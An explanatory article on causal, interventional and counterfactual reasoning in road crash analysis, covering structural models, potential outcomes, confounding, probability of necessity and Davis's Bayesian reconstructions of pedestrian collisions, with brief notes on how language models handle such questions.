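# Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning by Language Models in Traffic Safety Analysis

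## The causal questions asked about a crash

Traffic safety analysis is the study of why road crashes happen and what would make them rarer or less harmful. Most of its questions are causal, such as whether a driver's speed caused a particular death or whether a lower limit would prevent collisions on other streets. Researchers have begun asking language models these questions. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation piece by piece, and further training makes it follow instructions and work through problems. A vision-language model also takes images or video. How far to rely on the models' answers depends first on what the questions mean, which statisticians and traffic engineers had mostly worked out before language models existed.

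In an invented crash, a driver is doing 70 km/h in a 60 km/h zone when a pedestrian steps into the road. The driver brakes too late and hits him. A city analyst asks how often speeding drivers hit pedestrians. Her colleague asks what would happen to pedestrian collisions if all drivers kept to 60. A lawyer for the injured man asks whether this car would have hit him at 60. These questions need different information to answer, but they sound alike, and people often switch between them without noticing.

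### Association, intervention and counterfactual

How often speeding drivers hit pedestrians is a question of *association*. Answering it requires only counting, but the count must include speeding drivers who hit nobody. Police crash files leave those drivers out, so an analyst with only a crash file can't answer the question, but can calculate what share of the drivers who crashed were speeding.

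An *interventional question* is about what would follow from setting or changing something, without reference to how one particular event turned out. An example is what would happen if all drivers kept to 60. Data on drivers who already keep to 60 does not settle this, because they may use different streets, at different hours, from drivers who speed. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, makes the same point about prices. Sales records alone are not enough to determine what doubling a price would do, since customers may react differently from how they reacted when the price rose before. The analyst needs an experiment, or assumptions that can stand in for one.

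The lawyer's question is a *counterfactual question*, one about how an actual event would have gone if something in it had been different. Even a perfect experiment on other drivers is not enough to answer it, because nobody can rerun the same encounter at the lower speed. Evidence from the event itself also matters, such as the length of the skid marks or the distance the car threw the pedestrian.

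Pearl arranges the three kinds of question in a hierarchy. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one, so someone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but not the reverse. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that, for almost all systems of causes, data from one level cannot settle the questions above it, however much data there are. They also note that where scientists know the mechanisms themselves, as in Newtonian physics, they can compute any causal answer directly. A braking car comes close to that case, but a driver's choice of speed does not.

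The interventional and counterfactual answers can be completely different. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example in which a player stands to win $10,000 by calling a coin flip, calls heads and loses. Calling heads rather than tails makes no difference on average, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that this player called heads and lost, calling tails would have won the $10,000.

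### One equation with a hidden variable

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes, with a probability distribution over the unobserved causes. By assumption, when someone changes one variable from outside, the equations for the others still hold, which need not be true of an ordinary statistical fit. Setting the speed to 60, written do(X = 60), therefore means replacing the equation that normally determines speed with the constant 60.

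For the invented crash one equation is enough. Let X be the car's speed and let Y be 1 if the car hits the pedestrian and 0 if it does not. Let U be the highest speed from which the car would have stopped in time in that encounter. Then

Y = 1 if X > U, and Y = 0 otherwise.

The hidden variable U combines how far away the pedestrian was, how quickly the driver reacted and how well the tyres gripped. Suppose that U takes three values across all encounters of this kind and, for now, that it is independent of driving speed.

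| Stopping limit U | Share of encounters | At 70 km/h | At 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 90% | no collision | no collision |
| 65 km/h | 6% | collision | no collision |
| 50 km/h | 4% | collision | collision |

The table gives the interventional answer. If every driver drove at 70, 10% of encounters would end in a collision, compared with 4% at 60. These figures don't depend on whether the invented crash happened.

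*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) sets out a three-step procedure for answering the counterfactual question. The first step, *abduction*, infers the unobserved conditions of the actual event from the evidence it left. The car was doing 70 and hit the pedestrian, so U cannot have been 80. That leaves 65 and 50, whose shares of 6% and 4% become probabilities of 60% and 40%. The second step, action, deletes whatever made this driver do 70 and sets X = 60. The last step, prediction, runs the altered model with the updated probabilities for U. At 60, the car stops in time if U was 65 but not if U was 50, so the probability that it would have hit this pedestrian is 40%.

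The same model gives 4% for one question and 40% for the other. The difference comes entirely from abduction, because a collision is evidence that the encounter was a hard one. The remaining 60% is the *probability of necessity*, the probability that an event would not have occurred without a given factor, given that both were present. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), the procedure answers an interventional question if the abduction step is empty, and an associational question if the action step is empty.

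Suppose dashboard camera footage shows exactly when the pedestrian stepped out, and from this we can work out that the stopping limit U was 65. The counterfactual question then has a definite answer, which is that the car would have stopped at 60. The interventional question has the same answer when it is asked about encounters with a stopping limit of 65, because U is already known and nothing is left to infer by abduction.

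In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) use this fact to test language models. Their short computer programs contain a hidden random number. The model sees the output for one input and has to work out the output for another input with the hidden number unchanged. If the number is disclosed, the problem becomes interventional. The models they tested consistently failed at abduction, the step of inferring the hidden number. The researchers object that many earlier tests with counterfactual wording supplied every relevant fact, so a model could swap the input and calculate forwards. Crash questions can cause the same confusion. A prompt that gives the pedestrian's distance, the driver's reaction time and the grip of the road, and then asks what "would have happened" at 60, is worded as a counterfactual but can be solved as an interventional question.

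### Potential outcomes

Statisticians developed a similar approach using *potential outcomes*, the outcomes one case would have under each possible treatment. Every encounter has an outcome at 70, written Y(70), and an outcome at 60, written Y(60). The effect of the lower speed in that encounter is the difference between them. In the invented crash, Y(70) is 1 because the crash happened at 70, but Y(60) will stay unknown. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the name Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference to the fact that no one can observe both outcomes on the same unit.

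Holland described two ways around this problem. The scientific way assumes that the relevant conditions stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off believes she has seen both outcomes because she trusts that the wiring did not change in between. The statistical way estimates the *average treatment effect*, the mean difference between potential outcomes with and without a treatment over a stated population, instead of the effect in a single case. Crash reconstruction, which infers speeds, positions and timing from physical evidence, follows the scientific way, relying on constant laws of motion rather than unchanged wiring. Studies of speed limits and road markings mostly follow the statistical way. Holland warns that both depend on untestable assumptions.

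He also insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The question "Did speed cause the crash?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies the other speed. In the invented crash, the driver's speed has a 60% probability of necessity when the alternative is 60 km/h. The probability is 100% when the alternative is 50 km/h, because no stopping limit in the table is below 50.

In the toy example, the average treatment effect of keeping to 60 is a fall of 6 percentage points in the chance of a collision. The lower speed prevents a collision in six of 100 encounters and changes nothing in the other 94. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) uses a similar example, in which an event requires both a factor X and a much rarer hidden condition. X is necessary whenever the event occurs, but has no effect for the vast majority of units. The paper therefore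 prefers to explain rare events with interventional probabilities alone, because such explanations generalise and are easier to falsify. That is a good reason for someone choosing what to put in a road-safety programme, but it does not help a court that has to judge a single collision. An average can also hide harm in exceptional cases. In a medical example from *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a treatment has a 10% chance of doing harm because of a hidden condition, and a patient with that condition has a good outcome without the treatment and a bad one with it.

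Referring to "the" outcome at 60 assumes that the treatment comes in only one version and that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. Both assumptions can fail in road safety. Drivers who slow down for a camera may brake hard beside it and speed up afterwards, while drivers on a narrowed street may stay slow and watchful, so "keeping to 60" can refer to two different treatments. Units can also affect each other. Karwa, Slavković and Donnell (2011), in *Causal inference in transportation safety studies*, point out that poor visibility on one stretch of road can lead to a crash on the next.

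### Confounding, and what an experiment cannot supply

Comparing fast drivers with slow ones is not enough to estimate the average, because drivers choose their speeds. In an example without the assumption that speed is unrelated to the stopping limit, half of all encounters happen on open roads, where drivers spot pedestrians early, and half on cluttered streets with parked cars. Most of the speeding happens on the open roads.

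| | Collisions at 70 km/h | Collisions at 60 km/h | Share of the 70 km/h drivers | Share of the 60 km/h drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open roads | 6% | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Cluttered streets | 14% | 6% | 10% | 90% |

Averaged over the two kinds of road, the collision rates are still 10% at 70 and 4% at 60. An analyst who ignores the kind of road finds that 6.8% of drivers doing 70 hit a pedestrian, compared with 5.6% of drivers doing 60. The real effect is 6 percentage points, but the raw difference is only 1.2 because the fast drivers were mostly on the safer kind of road. The kind of road is a *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and outcome that makes a raw comparison misleading.

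The repair is to compare like with like. Within open roads the lower speed removes 4 points, within cluttered streets 8, and weighting each by its half of the encounters gives back the 6. In symbols, with L for the kind of road, the average treatment effect is

Σ P(L) × [P(Y = 1 | X = 60, L) − P(Y = 1 | X = 70, L)],

summed over the values of L. The variables that an analyst holds fixed in this way, so that she can read the comparison as a causal effect, form the *adjustment set*. Wang and colleagues give the usual graphical rule for choosing one. The set must block every path that links treatment and outcome through the causes of the treatment, and it must contain no consequence of the treatment. More variables are not always better, then. Adjusting for the speed at the moment of impact would be a mistake, since impact speed is one of the things that travelling speed changes.

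The adjustment set may be incomplete. Tired drivers might both speed and react slowly, and no crash file records tiredness reliably. Pearl (2018) works through the same three-variable case, in which one factor influences both treatment and outcome, and observes that its assumptions have no testable implications. The data therefore cannot show whether the adjustment set omits a confounder.

Randomising the speeds would remove the confounding but would not answer the lawyer's question. Suppose a trial randomly assigned drivers to 70 or 60 and found collision rates of 10% and 4%. In the first table, every encounter that ends in a collision at 60 would also have ended in one at 70, so the probability of necessity is 60%. But a slower car also reaches the crossing later, and might hit a pedestrian whom the faster car would already have passed. If all the collisions at 60 were of that sort, the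 trial would find the same two rates, but every collision at 70 would have been avoidable. The experiment alone therefore shows only that the probability of necessity is between 60% and 100%. As Wang and colleagues explain, it does not establish the dependence between the two potential outcomes, which no observed data can recover. An analyst needs a further assumption, such as that a lower speed never causes a collision.

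### How the two frameworks fit together

A structural causal model yields potential outcomes: substituting 60 into the equation while keeping U unchanged gives Y(60). Conversely, Wang and colleagues show that an analyst who starts with potential outcomes can construct a structural model by defining the hidden variable as the list of those outcomes. The first table is an example, with "stopping limit 65" and "collision at 70, none at 60" as two labels for the same encounter.

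*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) states the common view that the potential outcomes and structural model frameworks are formally equivalent under some common assumptions. Ibeling and Icard (2023) identified these assumptions in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*. A set of potential outcomes has a matching structural model exactly when it can be extended to cover every possible intervention while obeying two rules, composition and reversibility. Composition means that if a driver put at 60 would brake at a certain moment, also making him brake at that moment changes nothing else. Reversibility governs variables that influence each other. Ibeling and Icard suggest that apparent failures of such rules come from descriptions that are too coarse. For example, if "the driver braked" covers both a touch on the pedal and an emergency stop, making him brake might not reproduce the braking he would have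 done by himself.

In practice, the choice between the two frameworks depends on what the analyst knows. With potential outcomes, the analyst does not have to specify how the outcome comes about, which suits a comparison across hundreds of roads. A structural model requires that mechanism but can answer questions about single cases. The frameworks can also produce different estimates, even though they are equivalent in theory. Karwa and colleagues applied both to the same data on how well road markings reflect headlights at night, and found that the size of the estimated effect varied with the method and with which assumptions failed.

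In *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding*, Davis (2001) studies real collisions between cars and pedestrians in 60 km/h zones. He defines two potential outcomes for each encounter, one at the actual speed and one with the driver strictly obeying the limit, and computes the unobserved one with a structural model of braking and impact. For each collision, this gives a probability of necessity, which is the probability that the collision would not have happened if the driver had obeyed the limit. He adds up these probabilities to estimate how many of the collisions would have been prevented. Answers about single collisions can therefore help answer a policy question, provided that obeying the limit causes no collisions of its own.

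### Who asks, and from what records

Courts ask the counterfactual question. Pearl (2018) writes that a defendant in a civil case is responsible for an injury if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's action. The 60% in the toy example would narrowly pass that test. Wang and colleagues note a continuing discussion about whether legal decisions should rest on counterfactual or interventional quantities. Investigators also ask the counterfactual question, often on the courts' behalf. Davis reports that crash reconstruction developed mainly to serve the legal system, and that its standard definition of a causal factor is a circumstance "without which the result could not have occurred".

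Traffic engineers and policy makers mostly ask interventional questions. Engineers commonly base speed limits on the 85th percentile speed, which 85% of drivers do not exceed, and predict the benefit of a safety measure by applying a reduction factor from earlier studies to a crash count. Policy makers need the total benefit over a whole network to weigh against cost and delay. Karwa and colleagues distinguish the claim that Jane crashed because she was speeding from the claim that speeding causes crashes. They consider the general claim more useful for managing road safety and the particular claim a matter for reconstruction and liability.

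All of them draw on the same few kinds of record. A police crash report has coded fields, where an officer records the time, place, weather, road type, injuries and contributing factors. It usually also has a narrative of a paragraph or two in the officer's words. For the invented crash, the coded fields might include the speeding and the collision, X and Y in the equation, but almost nothing about U. The narrative might mention that the pedestrian came out from behind a van, which bears directly on U. Officers also measure the scene in serious cases. Davis uses the lengths of skid marks, the distance from the point of impact to where the pedestrian came to rest, and the severity of the injury.

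Coding a "contributing factor" on a crash report is a causal judgement, but the form rarely has a place to record what the officer compared the event with. Researchers who use the reports rely on these judgements. Karwa and colleagues, for example, excluded crashes that police attributed to alcohol, drugs or bad weather, because they wanted to study the road itself.

Video from dashboard, roadside or shop cameras can show when the pedestrian became visible, if a camera was pointing the right way. Many cars also carry an event data recorder, which stores speed and braking just before an impact but not the pedestrian's position. US rules long required five seconds of such data at two readings a second. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. At 70 km/h, that means a reading about every 2 metres instead of every 10.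 The timetable in the Federal Register (2026) phases in the change from September 2028, starting with a quarter of each manufacturer's applicable vehicles in the first year.

Language models receive these records mostly as text, and finding a cause stated in text is easy to confuse with causal reasoning. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) separates interventional and counterfactual questions from what it calls semantic causality, the causal information that a passage already expresses or implies. If the narrative of the invented crash reads "driver failed to stop due to excessive speed", a model can report speed as the cause by understanding the officer's sentence, without working out whether the car would have stopped from 60. Zhao and colleagues add that "intervention" in this literature means introducing an action into a described situation and asking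 for the likely outcome, rather than changing the process that generates the data. A model can answer such a question fluently even if nobody has specified an equation, a population or an adjustment set.

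## Whether a different action would have prevented one crash

Lawyers and crash investigators usually decide whether something caused a crash by asking whether the crash would have happened *but for* it. Davis, Pei and Morris (2005), in *Identification of Causal Factors and Potential Countermeasures for Fatal Rural Crashes*, break this test into three statements: A happened, B happened, and if A had not happened, B would not have happened. In their example, a drunk driver is waiting at a red light when another car hits him from behind. The crash file would probably record the crash as involving alcohol. But the other car would presumably have hit a sober driver at the same light, so the third statement is false and the alcohol was not a cause.

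Witnesses and blood tests can establish the first two statements, but nobody can observe the third. The probability of necessity measures how well the evidence supports it. For the invented crash, it is

P(Y(60) = 0 | X = 70, Y = 1, evidence),

the probability of no collision at 60, given that the driver was doing 70, that the car hit the pedestrian, and whatever else the investigators found. The earlier figure of 60% used no evidence beyond the speed and the collision itself. Marks on the road could move it a long way in either direction, but only if the analyst has equations that connect those marks to what the driver did. For a braking car, such equations exist.

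### Davis's model of a braking car

In Davis's 2001 model, a driver travelling at speed v notices a pedestrian when the car is a distance x from the point where they would collide. After a reaction time t the driver locks the brakes, and the car slows at a constant rate fg, where f is the friction between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The speed at impact, w, then depends on how much of the distance x is left for braking:

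- If x is less than vt, the car arrives before the driver brakes, and w = v.
- If x is more than vt + v²/(2fg), the reaction distance plus the braking distance, the car stops in time, and w = 0.
- Otherwise, w = √(v² − 2fg(x − vt)).

An investigator who arrives afterwards knows none of these quantities, but can measure traces that depend on them. The length of the skid mark depends mainly on speed and friction. In theory it is

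v²/(2fg) − (vb − fgb²/2),

where b is the short lag between locking the brakes and the tyres beginning to leave a mark. Real skid marks vary, so Davis allows the measured length an error of about 10%, close to what other researchers had found in controlled braking tests. If the car was already skidding when it hit the pedestrian, the part of the mark beyond the point of impact gives information about w.

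The throw distance d, from the point of impact to where the pedestrian came to rest, also depends on w. Davis fitted an equation to 55 crash tests with adult dummies:

ln d = −3.43 + 1.61 ln w,

with d in metres and w in km/h. Individual throws typically differ from this by about a quarter. The last piece of evidence is the injury. Davis fitted a model to published crash data that gives the probability of a slight, serious or fatal injury at each impact speed.

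Every unknown also needs a *prior distribution*, which describes how likely its values are before the analyst looks at this crash. Davis treated all values within a range as equally likely.

| Unknown | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Friction f | 0.45 to 1.0 | worn dry asphalt to new dry concrete |
| Reaction time t | 0.5 to 2.5 s | surprise braking tests |
| Lag b before the tyres mark | 0.1 to 0.5 s | brake tests |
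| Speed v | 18 to 180 km/h | wide enough to include anything reasonable |
| Distance x | 0 to 200 m | wide enough to include anything reasonable |

Davis updated these distributions with *Gibbs sampling*. The program starts with arbitrary values for all the unknowns. It redraws each one in turn from its probability distribution given the evidence and the current values of the others. After enough rounds, combinations of values appear in proportion to their probability given the evidence. Each combination is a possible history of the crash, with a speed, distance, reaction time and friction that together fit the marks on the road. Davis ran the program from three starting points, discarded the first 5,000 rounds each time and kept every tenth round of the next 50,000.

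In the counterfactual step, the program keeps each history's distance, reaction time and friction, replaces the speed with 60 km/h, and recalculates the impact speed. The share of histories in which the car now stops before impact is the probability that the collision would not have happened. This is the same procedure of abduction, action and prediction as before, with thousands of sampled histories instead of a table with three rows.

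### Eight Australian collisions

Davis applied the model to cases from *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, 1997), a study of serious crashes on Adelaide roads with a 60 km/h limit. Eight pedestrian collisions fitted the model, each a frontal impact by a single vehicle that had left signs of braking. Traffic on such roads averaged about 60 km/h, with an 85th percentile of about 80 km/h, so the limit was a candidate for raising under the usual engineering rule. Davis asked how many of the eight collisions would have been prevented if the drivers had obeyed the existing limit.

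| Collision | Probability that the car would have stopped from 60 | Probability that the driver exceeded 60 | Re-run from 60, method 1 | Re-run from 60, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 90% | stops | stops |
| 3 | 65% | 87% | stops | hits at 8 km/h |
| 7 | 63% | 91% | stops | hits at 11 km/h |
| 5 | 55% | 63% | hits at 14 km/h | hits at 14 km/h |
| 1 | 45% | 71% | hits at 30 km/h | hits at 30 km/h |
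| 4 | 43% | 64% | hits at 26 km/h | hits at 30 km/h |
| 6 | 29% | 42% | hits at 21 km/h | hits at 21 km/h |
| 8 | 3% | 9% | hits at 29 km/h | hits at 29 km/h |

In collisions 2, 3 and 7, the driver was probably speeding and would probably have stopped in time from a speed of 60. In collision 8, the driver was probably not speeding, and keeping to the limit would have made no difference. Davis regards the other four collisions as uncertain.

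The probability of stopping is never higher than the probability of speeding, because limiting the speed to 60 in the re-run does not change the outcome for a driver who was already doing 60 or less. In collision 1, there is a 71% chance that the driver was speeding and, if so, a 63% chance that keeping to 60 would have prevented the collision. Multiplying these gives the 45% in the table. Davis, Davuluri and Pei (2006), in *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk*, call this product the probability of avoidance and reserve "probability of necessity" for cases where the actual speed is known.

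The eight probabilities add up to an expected 3.8 collisions prevented. Davis compared this total with two conventional reconstructions, which assume a single value for each unknown. Method 1 uses the midpoints of the ranges above, such as a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, and predicts that three of the cars would have stopped. Method 2 uses the original Adelaide estimates, which are based on a slightly different braking model and other standard values, and predicts that only one would have stopped.

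The two conventional methods give different results for collisions 3 and 7. Under method 2, these cars are still moving at 8 and 11 km/h when they reach the pedestrian, so slightly more friction or a slightly quicker reaction would have stopped them. A method that uses single values must count each of these collisions as either prevented or not prevented, whereas a probability can fall in between. The probabilities add up to 3.8, which is closer to method 1's total than the individual cases would suggest. The three collisions that method 1 counts as prevented contribute only 2.0, and the four uncertain collisions, which both conventional methods count as zero, contribute 1.7. The choice of method could change a verdict in collision 5. Its 55% probability of being prevented meets a "more likely than not" test, but under both conventional methods the car still hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h.

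No one can check which total is right. If the eight cases are independent, the number prevented has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a true figure of three would be unsurprising and one would be rather low. The 3.8 also depends on the priors. A flat prior on speed makes 150 km/h as likely as 60 before the evidence is considered, although the Adelaide researchers had measured how fast people drove there. Researchers in Australia have continued to re-run reconstructed crashes. In *ECIS Report 2*, Fitzharris and colleagues (2022) changed the travel speed in detailed reconstructions of serious crashes in Victoria.

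### The invented crash, with numbers

Suppose a camera shows that the car in the invented crash was 50 m away when the pedestrian came into view, and a road test gives a friction coefficient of 0.7. The car was travelling at 70 km/h. Nobody knows the driver's reaction time, so the analyst tries the usual 1.5 seconds. At 70 km/h, the car covers 29 m before the brakes go on, which leaves 21 m for braking, and it hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. At 60 km/h, it would have covered 25 m before braking and 20 m while braking, stopping about 5 m short of the pedestrian.

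If the driver took 1.9 seconds to react, the answer changes.

| Reaction time | Driving at 70 km/h | Driving at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | hits at 35 km/h | stops after 45 m |
| 1.9 s | hits at 51 km/h | hits at 18 km/h |

The answer changes at a reaction time of about 1.8 seconds, and no police form or camera recorded the actual reaction time. A reaction time of 1.9 seconds is not unusual. *Developing and Validating a Model of Left-Turn Crashes* (Davis, Gao and Mudgal, 2018) used event recorder data to reconstruct six real crashes in which one car turned across another's path. The estimated reaction times of the oncoming drivers ranged from 0.4 to 3.5 seconds.

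The analyst can still calculate a probability using Davis's prior for reaction time, which allows anything from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The collision itself rules out reaction times below about 1.2 seconds, because a driver that quick would have stopped even from 70. The part below 1.8 seconds makes up 47% of the remaining range, so the probability of necessity is 47%. But three of the six reaction times from the left-turn crashes fall outside Davis's range. Extending the assumed range to 3.5 seconds lowers the probability to 27%, with no change in the evidence.

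This assumption matters less when there is more evidence. Under Davis's throw equation, an impact at 35 km/h throws an adult about 10 m, and one at 51 km/h about 18 m. A measured throw of 10 m would raise the probability of necessity from 47% to about 93%, while one of 18 m would lower it to about 22%. A clear skid mark could even make the reaction time irrelevant. If it shows that the car braked for 21 m before the impact, the car would have stopped in time from 60 km/h whatever the driver's reaction time, because it would have needed only 20 m and would have begun braking at least as far from the point of impact. Investigators can also use the marks to infer the driver's state. Davis, in *Indirect Clinical Evidence of Driver Inattention as a Cause of Crashes*, reconstructed four collisions to look for signs of inattention that no record contained.

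A yes-or-no collision outcome does not capture changes in severity. In the 1.9-second case, the lower speed does not prevent the collision, so by the but-for test speeding did not cause it. But the lower speed cuts the impact speed from 51 to 18 km/h, which in Davis's injury model reduces an adult pedestrian's chance of dying from about 8% to under 1%. If the pedestrian did die, the speeding probably caused the death even though it did not cause the collision. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the probability of necessity to ordered outcomes, which could include grades of injury. An analyst could then ask how likely a lower speed would have been to make the result less serious.

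### Several drivers, one crash

Many crashes have more than one but-for cause. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) describes a car that pulls out to overtake and collides with an oncoming car that is accelerating. Both drivers' actions were necessary for the collision. The paper ties causal necessity to the legal but-for test, but leaves the division of blame to the law and the circumstances. In *CrashAgent* (2025), a language model analyses crash reports and assigns responsibility, and a simulator then checks the result by changing a driver's behaviour. The paper acknowledges that changing the other driver's behaviour can also prevent the crash. Determining who started it therefore requires more than physics, such as the rules on right of way.

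Chains of braking cars spread the causes over more people. Davis and Swenson (2006), in *Collective responsibility for freeway rear-ending accidents?*, took three motorway collisions from video and estimated each driver's speed, following distance, reaction time and braking. They then used a simple model of rear-end crashes, which Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, also set out. A following driver collides when

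v₂h + v₁²/(2a₁) < v₂r + v₂²/(2a₂).

Here v₁ and a₁ are the leading car's speed and braking rate, v₂ and a₂ are the following car's, h is the time gap between the cars, and r is the following driver's reaction time. A driver whose reaction time is longer than the gap has to stop in a shorter distance than the car in front, which leaves the car behind less room to stop.

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 90 km/h and the first one brakes to a stop in 78 m. Each driver behind follows one second back but takes 1.5 seconds to react, and so has 12.5 m less to stop in than the car in front. The first follower has 66 m, the second has 53 m, and the third has 41 m, which is just enough on a good dry road. The fourth has only 28 m and crashes into the third. If any one of the four followers had reacted within a second, the fourth would have had at least 41 m and could have stopped, so each follower's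 slow reaction was a but-for cause of the crash.

Davis and Swenson found this pattern in all three real collisions. The colliding drivers' short following distances were probable causes, but in each case at least one driver further ahead had also probably reacted more slowly than the gap allowed. If that driver's reaction time had matched the gap, the collision probably would not have happened. That driver was not in the collision, so a police report might not mention the car. *What's really behind rear-end highway crashes?*, from the Center for Transportation Studies at the University of Minnesota, describes a later project there that applied the same idea to video of 41 waves of braking traffic to estimate how likely a crash is under given conditions.

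In the example, the four probabilities of necessity for a single crash add up to 4. They need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of responsibility. Davis's sum of 3.8 is valid because it adds the effect of one change, obeying the speed limit, across separate collisions. Adding the effects of different changes within one collision would count the same pedestrian several times.

The opposite problem arises when either of two drivers' conduct would have been enough to cause the crash. Suppose that in the invented crash, with the 1.5-second reaction time, a second car was following too closely to stop. If the first driver had kept to 60 and stopped 5 m short of the pedestrian, the second car would have pushed the first into him. If the second driver had kept back, the first, driving at 70, would still have hit him. Neither driver's conduct passes the but-for test, so each has a probability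 of necessity of zero, although the pedestrian would have been safe if both had driven properly.

One remedy is to change several things at once, as *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) does for a simulated vehicle that crashes among several obstacles. A necessary explanation is a smallest set of elements whose removal prevents the failure, and a sufficient explanation is a set enough to reproduce it. In the two-driver crash, the necessary set contains both drivers, and either of them alone is sufficient. The paper also notes that removing the obstacle the vehicle hit always prevents that particular crash, but explains little. Similarly, a pedestrian's presence passes the but-for test in every pedestrian collision. Another remedy is to test one driver while assuming that the other behaved properly. The first driver's speed then matters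 again, but the analyst has to justify assuming something that did not happen.

### Slower from when?

In their study of cars that ran off the road, Davis and colleagues count a speed as a cause only if "some other plausible speed" would have avoided the crash. The analyst also has to choose where the alternative speed begins. If the driver in the invented crash had done 60 instead of 70 for the last kilometre, he would have arrived nearly nine seconds later, and the pedestrian would probably have been across the road. But stopping to post a letter would probably have avoided the crash too. So would driving at 100 and passing before the pedestrian stepped out, though few people would conclude that 100 was a safer speed.

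Davis's 2001 model avoids this by changing the speed only from the moment the driver notices the pedestrian, with the car in the same place. This is a sensible convention for judging whether the speed was dangerous, but it ignores the extra time the pedestrian has to move before a slower car arrives. In the 1.9-second case, the slower car reaches the pedestrian about 0.9 seconds later. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover about 1.3 m in that time, perhaps enough to get clear of the car. The collision at 18 km/h might then not happen, which would change the answer to the but-for question again.

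Davis (2006), in the first report of *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk*, models the pedestrian's movement only in part. A car can avoid the pedestrian by stopping in time or by passing before the pedestrian reaches its path, but the simulated pedestrians run out and then stop in the road, so none of them gets across ahead of a slower car. Davis also defines the alternative explicitly. Under a strictly enforced limit of 25 mph (40 km/h), drivers who want to go faster do exactly 25, and everyone else drives as before. With this limit, simulated collisions per 1,000 pedestrians who ran out fell from 10 to 5 on one residential street and from 64 to 55 on another. The probability of necessity was therefore 50% on the first street and 14% on the second.

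An analyst could change factors other than speed, such as the driver's reaction time. In the 1.5-second version of the invented crash, a driver doing 70 would also have stopped in time if he had reacted in 1.1 seconds. "He was speeding" and "he was slow to react" are therefore both true but-for explanations of the same collision. An analyst who names only one has chosen which alternative to examine, and a court, a driving instructor and a road engineer might reasonably choose differently.

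### From single crashes to a crash modification factor

A different action can also cause crashes. *Monotonicity* is the assumption that it never does, so that no encounter that ends safely at 70 would have ended in a collision at 60. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much depends on it. If there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is at least

1 − (collision rate at 60) / (collision rate at 70).

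With monotonicity, the probability of necessity equals its lower bound, so the earlier range of 60% to 100% for the invented crash narrows to 60%. Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often required a factor to double the risk before holding someone responsible. If nothing confounds the comparison, doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least 50%, so the courts' rule is cautious.

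Confounding can make the formula very inaccurate. In the earlier example where fast drivers mostly used the safer roads, the raw collision rates of 6.8% at 70 and 5.6% at 60 give a probability of necessity of only 18%. Tian and Pearl's correction uses the 4% collision rate that would result if everyone drove at 60, and raises the probability to 65%, so a court relying on the raw rates would clear a driver whose speed had probably caused the collision.

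Davis and colleagues used the uncorrected formula for their run-off-road crashes because no equation described how the drivers had lost control. They had measured the speeds of other vehicles passing the same places in similar conditions, which removes some of the confounding. Such a result describes drivers at that speed in general and uses much less of the evidence from the crash itself than the pedestrian model does.

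Whether monotonicity is plausible depends on the action and on which crashes count. Davis considers it plausible for speed limits because of the mechanics of braking, provided that drivers already below the limit do not speed up to it. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong similarly assume that braking harder never causes a crash that would not otherwise have happened. This holds in their two-car model but can fail when a third car follows, because a driver who brakes harder to avoid the car in front leaves the car behind less room to stop.

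Monotonicity also determines what a set of reconstructed crashes can show about a safety measure. Engineers usually estimate a *crash modification factor*, the ratio of expected crashes with a measure to expected crashes without it, from crash counts at many sites. Davis and Gao (2019), in *Vehicle Automation and Transportability of Crash Modification Factors*, write it as a ratio of two interventional probabilities:

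P(crash | do(measure)) / P(crash | do(no measure)).

Some of the crashes that happen with the measure in place would have happened anyway, and the measure causes the rest. The factor is therefore the share of the original crashes that would still happen, plus the number of new crashes divided by the original number. Reconstruction can estimate only the first part, because records of crashes that happened without the measure do not include those it would have caused.

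Davis (2014), in *Crash reconstruction and crash modification factors*, therefore concludes that re-running reconstructed crashes gives a lower bound on the crash modification factor. The analyst needs an equation for the type of crash, another for the effect of the measure, and estimates of the initial conditions in each crash. If the measure's effect is monotonic, the bound equals the factor. In the Adelaide cases, 4.2 of the eight collisions would still have happened at 60, which gives a bound of 0.53. This is the best case for the measure, since any collisions it caused would raise the factor.

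The crashes also have to be representative, and these eight were not, because Davis included only cars that had left signs of braking. A driver slightly over the limit who hit the pedestrian before braking would almost always have hit him at 60 too, so including such drivers would raise the factor.

Davis's 2014 paper also gives a method for cases where the analyst lacks the equations for a simulation. The analyst has to find a set of crash conditions through which the measure has its whole effect, and predict how common those conditions would be with the measure in place. The analyst then weights each recorded crash by how much more or less common its conditions would become, so a crash whose conditions would become half as common counts as half a crash. This method does not need monotonicity, because the weights can exceed one.

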